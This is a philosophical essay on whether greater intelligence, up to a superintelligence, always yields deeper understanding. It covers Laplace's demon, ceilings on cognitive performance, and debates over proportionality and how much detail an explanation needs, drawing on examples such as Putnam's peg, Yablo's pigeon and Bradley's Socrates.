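# Whether greater intelligence always brings deeper understanding

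## What it would mean for understanding to have a limit

Understanding would have a limit if it could reach a level of detail past which more intelligence adds nothing, so a more intelligent mind would not always understand the world more deeply. Whether such a limit exists is a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and in the philosophy of science. The answer affects what a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best humans in almost every cognitive task, could come to know.

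The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of a mind without limits in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows, for a single instant, all the forces in nature and the position of every thing, and that can calculate without limit. It would work out the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and to it, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or in the past. Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon. Modern versions add the velocity of every particle, since in Newton's mechanics forces and positions alone do not determine what happens next.

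Laplace's model was astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one body and predicted its return. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and it came back in 1759. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different.

It is less clear whether the demon would also understand what it predicts. Suppose a bakery goes bankrupt. An economist explains that the interest on its loan rose while its sales stayed flat, and that it would have survived at the old rate. The demon knows the path of every particle in the shop, the bank and the court, and can predict the filing to the second, but a description of those particles doesn't identify anything as a debt. Similarly, a doctor treating a sailor with scurvy knows that months without vitamin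 C made the sailor's gums bleed and that lemons would have prevented it. The demon could predict each drop of blood, but it is unclear whether it would also know that lemons would have prevented the bleeding.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a case of this kind, taken from Robert Nozick. Martian physicists can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead from the motions of particles, without ever thinking of anyone as a broker. When a man orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Dennett argued that they would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements, made by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, he argued, someone who does not realise that a variety of devices would work in a spark plug's socket has not understood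 the engine.

The argument shows that perfect prediction does not guarantee understanding, but it gives no reason to think that a very powerful mind would lack understanding. Dennett himself pointed out that Martians who theorise and communicate must treat one another as having beliefs and desires, so they must have these concepts even if they don't apply them to us. The demon could also find out whether the bakery would survive at a lower interest rate by rerunning its calculation from a different starting state, provided that it knew which arrangements of particles amount to a lower interest rate.

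### Predicting without understanding, and the reverse

Knowledge, on the traditional analysis, is justified true belief, and it can be easy to acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) notes that a person can come to know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, with no idea why. A prediction states what will happen, while an explanation gives the reason something is so. Understanding is the grasp of that reason, including how the thing would have differed had its causes differed. Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* illustrates this with a view that goes back at least to Aristotle, on which someone who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why when she learns its cause. Many philosophers think understanding also requires an ability. A mechanic who understands engines can anticipate how changing one part will affect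 the others, even in an engine he has never seen.

How much the demon can explain depends on what counts as an explanation. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the subject in the 1960s, held that explaining why a metal bar rusted means deriving the rusting from the initial conditions (damp air, the make-up of the bar) and a law that connects them with rust. By that standard the demon can explain everything, because it derives events from laws and initial conditions. If an explanation must also identify which changes would have made a difference, the demon still has to work those out.

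The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often mistakenly think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle.

Tide tables show how well people can predict something without understanding it. *A Study in the Development of Primitive and Modern Tide Tables* (Hughes, 2005) reports that people gauged the tides by the position of the moon for over a thousand years. The oceanographer J. R. Rossiter traces the earliest recorded British efforts to John Wallingford, a thirteenth-century abbot of St Albans, more than 400 years before Newton published his theory of gravity. Anyone who could read such a table could tell when the water would be high without knowing why. Better theory later improved the tables, but people still didn't need to know the theory to use them. Richard and George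 Holden produced tables for Liverpool in 1770 from a long run of measurements at the dock, and the history site Tide and Time reports that they were so accurate that captains had to pay £5 if they did not use them. Rossiter remarks that the practical need for tide tables has seldom coincided with a wish to understand the tides fully.

Avalanches are the opposite case, because people can understand why one happened without being able to predict the next one precisely. Schweizer, Reuter and colleagues (2016), in *Avalanche Release 101*, describe how a slab of dry snow comes loose. A weak layer beneath the slab fails at some spot, a crack begins to spread from there and runs through the layer across the slope, and the slab finally tears and slides. Someone who understands this sequence knows why the slope gave way and that it would have held without the weak layer. Yet Meloche (2024) describes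 slab avalanches of this type as the hardest to predict and the deadliest. Researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute for Forest, Snow and Landscape (WSL) write in *Avalanche Formation and Dynamics* that nobody can yet predict the exact location, time and extent of an avalanche, because snow has a complex microstructure and its layers vary across a slope. They add that better prediction will require a better understanding of the processes, so understanding contributes to prediction even though it does not guarantee it.

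### Grain

The earlier point about avalanches applies only to exact predictions. Forecasters do make less detailed ones when they rate the avalanche danger of a whole region for the coming day.

Grain is the level of detail at which a description distinguishes states of the world. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If a description gives each molecule three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, it needs about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers in all. A thermometer gives one. In an ordinary gas the temperature *T* is tied to the molecules' average energy of motion by

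average of ½*mv*² = (3/2)*kT*,

where *m* is a molecule's mass, *v* its speed and *k* a constant of nature. Every arrangement of the molecules with the same average energy therefore falls into the same group. To sort many fine states into coarser ones like this, and then describe the system by the groups, is coarse-graining. It works in one direction only: anyone who had all the velocities could compute the temperature, but nobody can recover the velocities from the temperature. A finer grain means more distinctions, and these need not concern smaller objects. A thermometer marked in tenths of a degree gives a finer description than one marked in whole degrees.

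Whether the lost detail matters depends on the question. Someone predicting how the pressure in a sealed bottle will change as it warms needs only the temperature, since the pressure rises in proportion to it. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being who works a door between two chambers of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. A thermometer wouldn't help that being, because it can't show how fast each molecule is moving.

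Human behaviour is also easier to predict at some levels of detail than at others. Dennett observes that nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though we can be very confident that he will not buy utilities today. In another example, a Martian and an Earthling hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who will be home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. The Earthling correctly predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate every time the car brakes or turns on its way there, while the Earthling uses a tiny fraction of that information.

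### Where a ceiling can come from

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) asked whether there are "ceilings" on what intelligence can do, even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that is still bound by the laws of physics. A ceiling is a limit on performance or understanding that more cognitive power alone cannot raise. Cognitive power is the speed, memory, search ability, and quality of concepts and inferences that a mind brings to a given body of evidence.

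A limit to understanding can come from the subject itself. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A player who knows the right reply to every position has nothing left to learn about playing well, however intelligent she is.

A limit can also lie in the knower's access to the subject. In an example from Laplace, one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who knows just this should put the chance of drawing a black ball from C at one third. If she learns that A holds white balls, the chance becomes one half, and if she learns that B does too, she is certain. Her intelligence has not changed, and a genius who did not know what A and B hold would still put the chance at one third. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder discusses a more extreme case, the graviton, which would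 carry gravity if gravity follows quantum rules. She cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter would not register a single graviton in the lifetime of the universe, and that any improvement to the detector would make it collapse into a black hole.

The limit can also lie in the make-up of the knower's mind. A dog would never learn calculus, even if it thought ten times faster. Some philosophers suspect that human minds have similar gaps, a condition they call cognitive closure. This kind of limit applies only to certain kinds of minds, and it is the only one of these limits that changes when the mind improves. Hossenfelder, who counts the finite human brain among the obstacles to physics, thinks that evolution or design might improve it and leaves open whether the improvement could go on forever.

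In practice the boundaries are not perfectly sharp, because a more intelligent mind may build a better telescope and so gain access to more evidence. But it still has to collect that evidence, and could not have got it by thinking harder about what it already had.

Laplace thought the limits of understanding came entirely from the mind trying to understand. He held that an air molecule is as predictable as a planet, and that the human mind moves closer to the vast intelligence he imagined but remains "infinitely removed" from it. Heninger and Johnson respond by pointing to chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some systems, which makes long forecasts from approximate data unreliable.

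Hossenfelder argues that nobody can be sure a limit on understanding is final. Physicists prove theorems about mathematical models, and since no one can verify that a model describes the world truly, a proof of impossibility is only as good as its assumptions. This seems right for any limit that rests on a physical theory, including the one involving the graviton. The argument is weaker for noughts and crosses, because people made the rules and there is no further reality that the rules could misdescribe.

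### Headroom

Headroom is the distance between present human performance on a task and the task's ceiling. Heninger and Johnson give several reasons why people assume there is plenty of it: it would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum possible intelligence, machines already beat people at some tasks, and Laplace's picture suggests that more calculation always helps. They also point out that headroom can be small either because humans already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because the task is so hard that nobody can do it well.

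A fair lottery is an example of a task with a low ceiling. With a million tickets, the best anyone can do is name the winner one time in a million, and a superintelligence with the same evidence would do no better than a child. Laplace's demon would win every time because it knows the position of each ball in the drum, so the ceiling comes from limited access to information. Poor human results alone do not show whether a task has a low ceiling. People might be bad at forecasting something because it resembles a lottery, or because they have not yet found the right method, in which case the room for improvement could be very large.

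A ceiling is also different from diminishing returns. Let *n* stand for cognitive power on some scale, and compare a task on which a mind scores 1 − 1/*n* with one on which it scores log₁₀ *n*. As *n* goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, 1 − 1/*n* goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. It keeps rising but never passes 1, so the first task has a ceiling at 1. Over the same range, log₁₀ *n* goes from 1 to 2 to 3. Each further point takes ten times the power, but a large enough *n* can reach any score. The two tasks can be hard to tell apart from early scores, because on both of them each further gain of the same size takes a larger increase in power. Heninger and Johnson mention logarithmic returns of this kind for forecasts of chaotic systems, but there the precision of the starting data has to grow, and more thinking can't supply that precision.

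### Two views of where explanation ends

On one view, minds can keep finding finer explanations for as long as they improve. In an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but she will keep asking questions until she sees how it produces the effect. Bradford Skow similarly argues that a person can know that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid and still not understand why it turned red. To understand that, she would need to know how acid turns the paper red. The answer raises another question about the molecules in the dye, and each further answer raises another. Each answer also adds knowledge of what would have happened under other conditions, such as with a different dye. If understanding consists partly in having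 such knowledge, a mind that has more of it understands more, and there is no obvious point at which its understanding would stop growing.

The rival view is that understanding of a given question is complete at some level of detail. Grimm objects that requiring knowledge of underlying mechanisms would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook who knows that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions understands why they are watering, even if she knows no chemistry. Michael Strevens makes the view more precise by arguing that explanations work by identifying difference-makers, factors whose change would have changed the thing being explained. Boyle's law, for example, says that a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure when its volume halves. Real molecules attract one another weakly over long distances, but a physicist can set those forces to zero and still derive the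 law, so they make no difference to it. Including them would make the account of the gas more accurate but would not help explain why the gas follows the law.

Much of the dispute is about whether "How does acid turn litmus red?" is part of the question "Why did this paper turn red?" or a new question. If it is new, the questions could be endless even though each has a complete answer. Paulina Sliwa's position makes this harder to settle, because she grants that the cook understands, though perhaps not a lot. If understanding of a single question comes in degrees, anyone who believes it can be complete has to show that there is a highest degree, and that an explanation reaches it long before it gets down to the level of atoms. Strevens has a fair case that this is true for Boyle's law. If so, a superintelligence could know vastly more about the gas than any physicist and still have nothing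 to add to the physicist's answer.

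## Why a more detailed explanation can be a worse one

Strevens's treatment of Boyle's law is part of a wider argument that adding true detail to an explanation can make it worse. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in their *Introduction* to the collection *Levels of Explanation*, report that philosophers have gradually come to agree that the best explanations need not come from fundamental physics. Showing that understanding has a limit requires the stronger claim that, for at least some questions, a full physical account would add nothing to the explanation people already have.

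### The peg, the rabbit and the pigeon

In 1975, Hilary Putnam gave the example of a rigid board with two holes, a square one an inch wide and a round one an inch across. A rigid square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. The coarse explanation is that the peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner, since the diagonal of a square is √2 times its side, and neither the peg nor the board can give way to let it through a one-inch circle. The fine explanation lists the position of every molecule in the peg and the board and calculates, collision by collision, how the peg comes to a stop. According to Jansson, in *The Explanatory Value of Selecting the Appropriate Scale(s)*, Putnam's intuition is that this calculation would not explain the result even if somebody had it. A weaker version of the intuition is that the calculation would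 explain the result, but less well than the geometry does.

The more detailed explanation doesn't show how little the particular molecules matter. An oak peg and a brass one would stick for the same reason, and a square peg 0.7 inches wide would slip through. Nobody could learn either fact from a list of the positions of one peg's molecules.

Alan Garfinkel (1981) asks why a fox ate a particular rabbit. The detailed explanation is that the rabbit came within that fox's reach at a certain moment, and the general one is that the area had a lot of foxes. The detailed explanation leaves out that if the rabbit had taken a different path, another fox would probably have caught it. A farmer who wanted to save rabbits would learn little from the route this one took. But the general explanation is incomplete too, because a large number of foxes makes a rabbit's death likely but not certain, and doesn't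 explain why this rabbit died while its neighbour lived. The example is therefore weaker evidence than Putnam's that detail adds nothing.

In Stephen Yablo's example (1992), a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. We could say she pecked because the target was scarlet or because it was red. Woodward (2021) explains in *Proportionality* that "scarlet" is too specific, since it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

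### Causes in proportion to their effects

Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, bases his verdict on proportionality, the demand that a stated cause contain enough detail to secure its effect and no more. The test for it uses one definition:

*x* screens off *y* from an effect if the effect would still have happened had *x* occurred without *y*.

The test is to compare a possible cause with more specific and less specific versions of itself. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version, and no less specific version screens it off. Red passes this test. It screens off scarlet, which is too specific, because Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. "Coloured" is too vague to screen off red, because she would have ignored a target that was coloured but not red.

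The test does not inherently favor less detailed descriptions. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson, describing the color as crimson would pass the test and describing it as red would fail.

Yablo intended the test for a problem in the philosophy of mind. A headache makes someone wince, but the brain state that accompanies the headache can seem to be the whole cause of the wince. Yablo replies that the person would still have winced if the same pain had accompanied a somewhat different brain state. The pain is therefore more proportional to the wince than the brain state is.

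Strict proportionality implies that the target's scarlet colour did not cause Sophie to peck. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to such strict versions. Suppose that a quantity *Y* depends on another, *X*, and is 6 when *X* is either 3 or 22. If *X* is 3, it seems true that this caused *Y* to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward accepts the objection and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his view, a causal claim can go wrong by asserting a dependence that does not exist, as when someone says Sophie pecked because the target was coloured. It can also omit a dependence that does exist, which is the only thing wrong with saying she pecked because it was scarlet. If Woodward is right, someone could keep the word "scarlet" and repair the explanation by adding that other shades of red would also have made her peck, so the extra detail is not itself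 the problem.

Still, a true detail can make an explanation worse if it is listed as a cause. Clarke (2015), in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, imagines a woman, Eve, who hallucinates after taking more than 1,000 mg of mescaline. Suppose someone explains that she hallucinated because she took over 1,000 mg and is a lawyer. Both statements are true, but the explanation is wrong. Clarke argues that mentioning her profession implies something false about what would have happened if she had done a different job. A speaker who added that her profession made no difference would presumably mislead nobody.

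### Depth

In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward compare correct explanations by their depth, which they measure by the range of "what if things had been different" questions that someone could answer with the explanation. They call Newton's explanation of the tides deep, and they call it shallow to explain that a car accelerated because the driver pressed the pedal. With Newton's theory, one can work out that the moon's tidal pull would double if the moon were twice as heavy and grow eightfold if it were half as far away. Someone who knows only that pressing the pedal speeds up the car can't tell what would happen with an empty tank.

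Clarke compares two rules about mescaline that both apply to every mammal. The first gives the threshold dose for hallucinations, based on the mammal's species, sex and body mass. The second says only that doses between 5,000 and 5,001 mg cause hallucinations and doses between 0 and 1 mg do not. Either rule predicts what will happen to Eve at 5,000.5 mg, but only the first gives an answer for 2,000 mg, so it explains her case more deeply. It is less clear that Eve's hallucination becomes easier to understand because the rule also covers a rhesus monkey. For Hitchcock and Woodward, depth comes from the range of changes a rule covers rather than the number of individuals it applies to.

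This measure does not by itself favour coarse explanations. A complete physical account of Sophie would cover every shade of red, as well as what happens if she is tired or disease has damaged her retina. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, reports that Woodward's later work permits coarse descriptions but does not require them. Critics observed that fundamental physics would then satisfy his standard best. He replied that such explanations are never available in practice, because nobody knows the exact physical state of a pigeon or the exact laws.

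That is a good reason for human scientists to use coarse explanations, but not for Laplace's demon, which knows the exact state of the universe and its laws. On this version of the view, the best explanation becomes more detailed as the knower gains information and the ability to use it, and understanding can keep deepening until it reaches fundamental physics. Arguing for an earlier limit requires the further claim that irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse, or at least adds nothing to it.

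### Removing whatever makes no difference

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens counts everything that causally influences an event as a candidate for its explanation but includes only the influences that made a difference, according to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. To find them, he starts with a model, a set of true statements about causes and laws from which the event follows. He removes a statement and checks whether the event still follows from the rest. If it does, he leaves the statement out; otherwise, he tries to replace it with a less specific one. He stops when the event would no longer follow if he removed or loosened anything else.

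For the peg, the model might start with the position of every molecule in the peg and the board, the strength of the push, the pull of the moon and the colour of the board. The colour and the moon's pull can go, because without them the model still implies that the peg gets stuck. Without the molecules it would not, but a looser statement can replace them, such as that the peg and board are rigid and the peg is a square 0.98 inches wide. Even that width is more exact than necessary, because any square peg wider than 0.71 inches has a diagonal longer than the hole is wide. The procedure ends there, because if the statement also allowed narrower pegs, it would no longer follow that the peg gets stuck.

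The procedure can loosen an explanation too far. Sophie would also peck if somebody fed her, tickled her chin or passed a current through part of her brain. Her pecking therefore still follows from the statement "she saw a red target, or got food, or had her chin tickled, or received a current", which is less specific than "she saw a red target" but a much worse explanation. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* takes this example from Laura Franklin-Hall. Strevens answers that a good model must be cohesive, meaning that all the possibilities it covers produce the effect by the same kind of process. Food and red targets act on a pigeon differently, so they don't belong in the same model.

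It is hard to say what makes two processes the same kind. Strevens judges this by their physical similarity, but a higher interest rate can ruin a bakery whether its bank keeps accounts on paper or on a computer, and those are very different physical processes. Brian Weatherson suggests that the processes only have to look alike from the point of view of the relevant science, here economics. The two disagree about how coarse an explanation should become, but both would leave out molecular detail, and removing detail is enough to establish the limit to understanding.

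### What the Martians would see

Dennett's Martians, who can predict a stockbroker's order without having the concept of a broker, are like someone who has the molecular account of the peg. They know only how the broker's fingers move. In Yablo's terms, the order screens off those movements, which means that the same effects would have followed if the broker had placed the order with different movements.

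Minds this powerful would probably notice. Like the demon with the bakery's loan, they could rerun their calculation with changes, such as having the broker type instead of speak. But to know in advance which changes would make no difference to the share price, they would need a rule for what counts as an order. Yablo cites a remark by W. V. Quine that suggests they could not easily state such a rule in terms of particles. A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states would count as that desire, and Quine thought they were too varied for any manageable anatomical description to cover, even for someone who knew all about cats. The arrangements of particles that count as an order for shares must be at least as varied. A Martian who wanted the rule would have to form the concept of an order or work from an impossibly long list.

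A mind with enormous speed and memory but poor concepts might therefore miss the broker. A mind that was strong in every respect, including its concepts, could very probably see both the particles and the broker, but it might still have no reason to look. In a passage that Jansson quotes, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that an omniscient being with no particular interests, which never thought of events in general terms, would never ask why anything happened. Greater intelligence would not give such a being explanations, because it would still have no questions for them to answer.

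A mind that saw both levels would understand more than one that saw only the broker. Robertson and Wilson point out that explanations at different levels usually don't compete. Lightning may explain a bushfire at the level of weather, and climate change may explain it at the level of climate, and a full understanding includes both. But the finer explanation may still add nothing to the answer when the question is one the coarser explanation addresses.

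Some advantages of coarse explanations would disappear for a superintelligence. Jansson describes a bead that slides without friction down a wire coiled like a spring. Someone can calculate its motion in tiny steps, from gravity and the push of the wire at each point, without noticing that its speed depends only on how far it has dropped. A bead that starts at rest and drops a distance *h* reaches the speed √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. After a drop of 20 centimetres it moves at about 2 metres per second, however many turns the wire has made. Viewing the whole wire makes this easier to see but adds no new force. Jansson remarks that the value of a derivation from fundamental physics depends crucially on whether we should hold our own cognitive abilities fixed when we judge it. A superintelligence wouldn't need the easier view, but the bead's sideways position would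 still make no difference to its speed.

### The case for adding every detail

The opposing view is that more detail always improves an explanation, and that people prefer less detailed ones only because they have limited time and interest. In 1981 Peter Railton introduced the idea of an ideal explanatory text, which contains everything that could be relevant to explaining an event. Nobody could write or read such a text. Real explanations convey part of it, so a person who learns a further detail has more of the text.

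Elliott Sober applied a similar thought to Putnam's peg in 1999. He argued that the molecules may interest someone else even if they do not interest Putnam, and that an explanation can tell people more than they want to hear and still be an explanation. This is a persuasive reply to Putnam's strongest claim, that the molecular account would explain nothing. It also raises doubts about arguments from examples, because a feeling that the coarse answer is better might only reflect what most people care about. Woodward knows of only one series of experiments on whether people's causal judgements favour proportional causes, by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng, which found a strong effect. That result does not show whether people are responding to the explanation or to their own limits.

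In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley (2018) develops the most careful version of the opposing view. He divides an explanation into a base, which states what happened, and a link, which connects it with the result. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, whom anyone's cough would have annoyed. The most informative base is "Bob coughed", because it entails that someone coughed. The most informative link is "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers Bob and everyone else. The explanation is therefore most informative when Bob's name appears in the base but not in the link. Bradley argues that people have mistaken the benefit of a general link for a benefit of leaving out details.

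Bradley uses the same idea to explain why some detailed explanations seem so poor. Suppose water boils in a sealed glass container until the glass cracks. Citing only the momentum with which one particular molecule hit the glass is a bad explanation, since that molecule might have been moving unusually fast by chance in cool water. Bradley thinks this explanation contains too little about the other molecules. A description of all of them would include the fact that the water was boiling, and would explain the crack at least as well as that fact alone. Garfinkel's rabbit example seems open to the same reply, because the path of one fox leaves out all the other foxes, while a complete detailed description would include them.

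Less detailed explanations can also be empty. Bradley recalls Molière's joke that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". This explanation applies to every possible sleeping drug, but the patient learns nothing from it.

To show that detail can keep improving an explanation, Bradley imagines a curious woman in ancient Greece who asks why Socrates died. She learns that he drank poison, then that the poison was hemlock. A modern biologist explains that hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the nervous system. A chemist adds that coniine blocks the receptors that make muscles contract, and a physicist explains how the molecules interact. Bradley thinks every answer improves the explanation and that only the fundamental laws would end her questions.

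Bradley argues that each additional fact makes an explanation objectively better, because any fact could matter to someone with the right background knowledge. His example is the fact that Socrates held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. He imagines a god called Dexter who gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand. Someone who knew about Dexter, and knew that Socrates was right-handed, would be puzzled by his death until she heard which hand he had used. But the example seems to prove less than Bradley concludes. The choice of hand makes a difference to whether Socrates lives only if Dexter exists, and a fact isn't part of the actual explanation just because it would explain something under other circumstances.

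### Where the explanation of the peg ends

Bradley and Strevens agree more than they appear to. In Bradley's scheme, understanding requires information about what would have happened under other conditions, and the link holds that information. He agrees with Strevens that the link should leave out details that make no difference. Bob's name belongs in the base. The conductor may want to know it so that he can glare at the right person, and anyone who learns it knows more about what happened, but it doesn't help them understand how the conductor's mood depended on the cough.

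The chemist's answer about Socrates does add to the understanding of his death, because even after he drank the hemlock, he might have lived if something had kept the coniine from his muscles. By contrast, once the peg's shape, size and rigidity are fixed, no rearrangement of its molecules will get it through the hole. Any rearrangement that would help, such as shaving off the corners, changes the shape. An explanation is complete when, given the facts it states, no change in finer detail would have altered the outcome. The explanation of the peg reaches that point much earlier than the explanation of Socrates' death, and some questions may have no such point above the level of atoms.

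Even simple cases can have strange exceptions. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* mentions that some physically possible ways of showing Sophie a red target would also throw off a particle with enough momentum to kill her, so a red target doesn't strictly guarantee a peck. Laplace's demon could check that no such particle was present, and to that extent its explanation would be slightly better than the trainer's.

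How much detail an explanation needs also depends on how the outcome is described. Geometry explains why the peg did not go through, but explaining why it stopped with a dent a fifth of a millimetre deep in one corner requires facts about the wood, because a more exact effect calls for a more exact cause. Philosophers disagree about whether the person asking decides which of these outcomes an explanation has to cover. Either way, the limit on useful detail applies to explanation, not prediction. Predicting the dent would require the extra detail, and there are mathematical tests for whether a coarse description has left out anything that would improve a forecast.

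If the argument succeeds, a superintelligence that knew the position of every molecule would still answer Putnam's question as he did, by saying that the peg gets stuck because its diagonal is longer than the hole is wide. It could also ask why brass is rigid, and would then have to consider the forces between atoms. Or it could ask why so many different arrangements of atoms behave in the same way at larger scales. Robert Batterman, whom Jansson also quotes, thinks that explaining individual systems in terms of their parts leaves that question unanswered, however much it reveals about each system. A more intelligent mind might find answers to these further questions that no human has thought of, but they would not replace Putnam's answer to his own question.

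## Whether the right level of detail depends on who is asking

A geometric explanation of Putnam's peg may be complete, but this limits understanding only if it is complete for everyone. If the right level of detail depends only on facts about the event, more intelligence cannot change it. If it also depends on what the knower wants and can do, a more powerful agent may need more detail, and its explanations could keep improving long after ours had stopped.

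People with different interests ask different questions. A carpenter may ask why the peg stuck, and a chemist why the wood is stiff. The harder issue is whether one of two people asking the same question about the same event could need a more detailed answer because of her aims or abilities.

### Scarlet or cyan

Proportionality seemed to determine the right level of detail without regard to anyone's interests, as when it favoured "red" over "scarlet" in explaining why Sophie the pigeon pecked. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that proportionality favours "red" only if we have already ruled out certain ways of describing the cause.

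Franklin-Hall is criticising Woodward's theory, which treats causes and effects as variables, features that can take at least two values. To say that the scarlet target caused the peck, we must therefore also say what the alternative was. If the alternative is any target that isn't scarlet, the explanation is wrong, because Sophie the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one. But we could instead choose a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, as Woodward's definition of proportionality required at the time. "Red or not red" passes the same test, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer it. Franklin-Hall thinks that a variable as detailed as "scarlet or cyan" exists for any event that has a cause.

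An obvious repair is to require that the variable cover every way the effect could occur or fail to occur. Scarlet and cyan would fail this requirement because they leave out most colours. Franklin-Hall replies that the requirement goes too far, because it favours long lists of unrelated causes, such as red targets, food and tickling. Suppose rabbits in some area have become scarce because the number of foxes rose. Under the requirement, an ecologist should say instead that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows. No ecologist would offer that explanation, since it gives almost no information about what happened.

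Woodward also values stability, meaning that a causal relationship holds under a wide range of background conditions. This seems to favour shorter lists, because every item on a list needs its own conditions. Sophie can't see a red target without light, and may not notice food unless the air carries its smell. But Franklin-Hall points out that we could write those conditions into the variable, so that it covers a red target in good light, food in moving air, and so on. No background condition could then disrupt the relationship, and Woodward's criteria would again favour the longest list.

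Franklin-Hall ends with two possible solutions. One is to allow only "natural" variables, which match real divisions in the world. Every knower would then have the same levels of detail to choose from, but she suspects that philosophers would identify the natural variables by copying whatever scientists already use. The other is to appeal to human interests or abilities. John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that people can currently manipulate. It is easier to change someone's behaviour by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which would be a reason to explain the behaviour in psychological terms. Franklin-Hall objects that the right explanation would then depend on which tools are currently available, and that nobody manipulates the objects of astrophysics. If Campbell were right, a being that could adjust neurons one at a time would not have that reason to prefer psychological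 explanations.

### The Goldilocks problem

Brian Weatherson named the "Goldilocks problem", the difficulty of saying what makes an explanation neither too detailed nor too vague. Blanchard (2020) argues in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that Woodward's theory can solve it without appealing to natural variables or human interests. On that theory, the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have altered the outcome, where an intervention changes one factor and nothing else.

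In one of Blanchard's examples, Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. We could say that it broke because

- the rock was travelling at 3.8 metres per second and not at 2,
- the rock was travelling faster than 3 metres per second, or
- either the rock was travelling faster than 3 metres per second or a bomb went off nearby.

"Faster than 3" is better than "3.8 and not 2" because it includes the same information and also covers every other speed. It implies that slowing the rock below 3 would have been enough to save the window. "The rock or a bomb" doesn't imply this, because it leaves open that a bomb did the damage. It also leaves open that stopping a bomb would have saved the window, even though there was no bomb.

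The cases differ because a rock has only one speed at a time, while a rock and a bomb can arrive together. Blanchard concludes that an explanation should cover the alternatives to the actual cause but leave out separate causes that played no part. This deals with both of Franklin-Hall's problems. A target has one colour, so an explanation should cover all the colours, not just scarlet and cyan. Foxes and floods can occur together, so the ecologist should leave out the flood.

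I think this is a good reply, and it means the best level of detail doesn't depend on who is asking. The answer to whether the window would have survived a slower rock is the same for Suzy, a glazier and a superintelligence. Blanchard lets the audience matter in one respect. If two laboratory workers know that the pigeon's room contains a red triangle and a red square, it helps to tell them that the pigeon saw the triangle. But this only helps them identify the object and adds nothing about how the peck depended on its colour.

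The window is an easy case, however, because there is a sharp threshold at 3 metres per second, and many causes have no such threshold. Every speed above it has the same result, so grouping those speeds together loses nothing.

### Causes that only change the odds

Smoking makes lung cancer more likely, and different kinds of smoking may carry different risks. In The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, the philosopher David Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo imagine that smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years is slightly more dangerous than smoking 20 cigarettes a day of another brand. Dividing people into smokers and non-smokers would then leave out how the risk depends on the brand. They call this lossy compression, a simplification that loses some information about the effect, and they think people accept it whenever they say that smoking causes cancer.

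Kinney (2019), in *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations*, disputes the popular argument that a more proportional cause gives a more abstract, and therefore deeper, explanation. Kinney argues that this does not hold in general for probabilistic causes. The cigarettes illustrate one way it can fail. If the more proportional variable is the one that carries more information about when the effect will occur, then the variable that distinguishes the brands is more proportional, even though it is less abstract. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, use measures from information theory to reach a related conclusion, that proportionality is irrelevant to whether a coarse explanation can stand on its own.

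If proportionality were the only standard, the best account of how cancer depends on smoking would have to include every detail that changed the risk, even by one part in a million. Woodward denies that the standard varies with particular people's interests. Replying on The Brains Blog, he points out that a coarse description can sometimes keep almost all of the relevant information, as temperature and pressure do for a dilute gas. That answers the worry for gases, but with cigarettes somebody still has to decide whether a small difference in risk is worth including.

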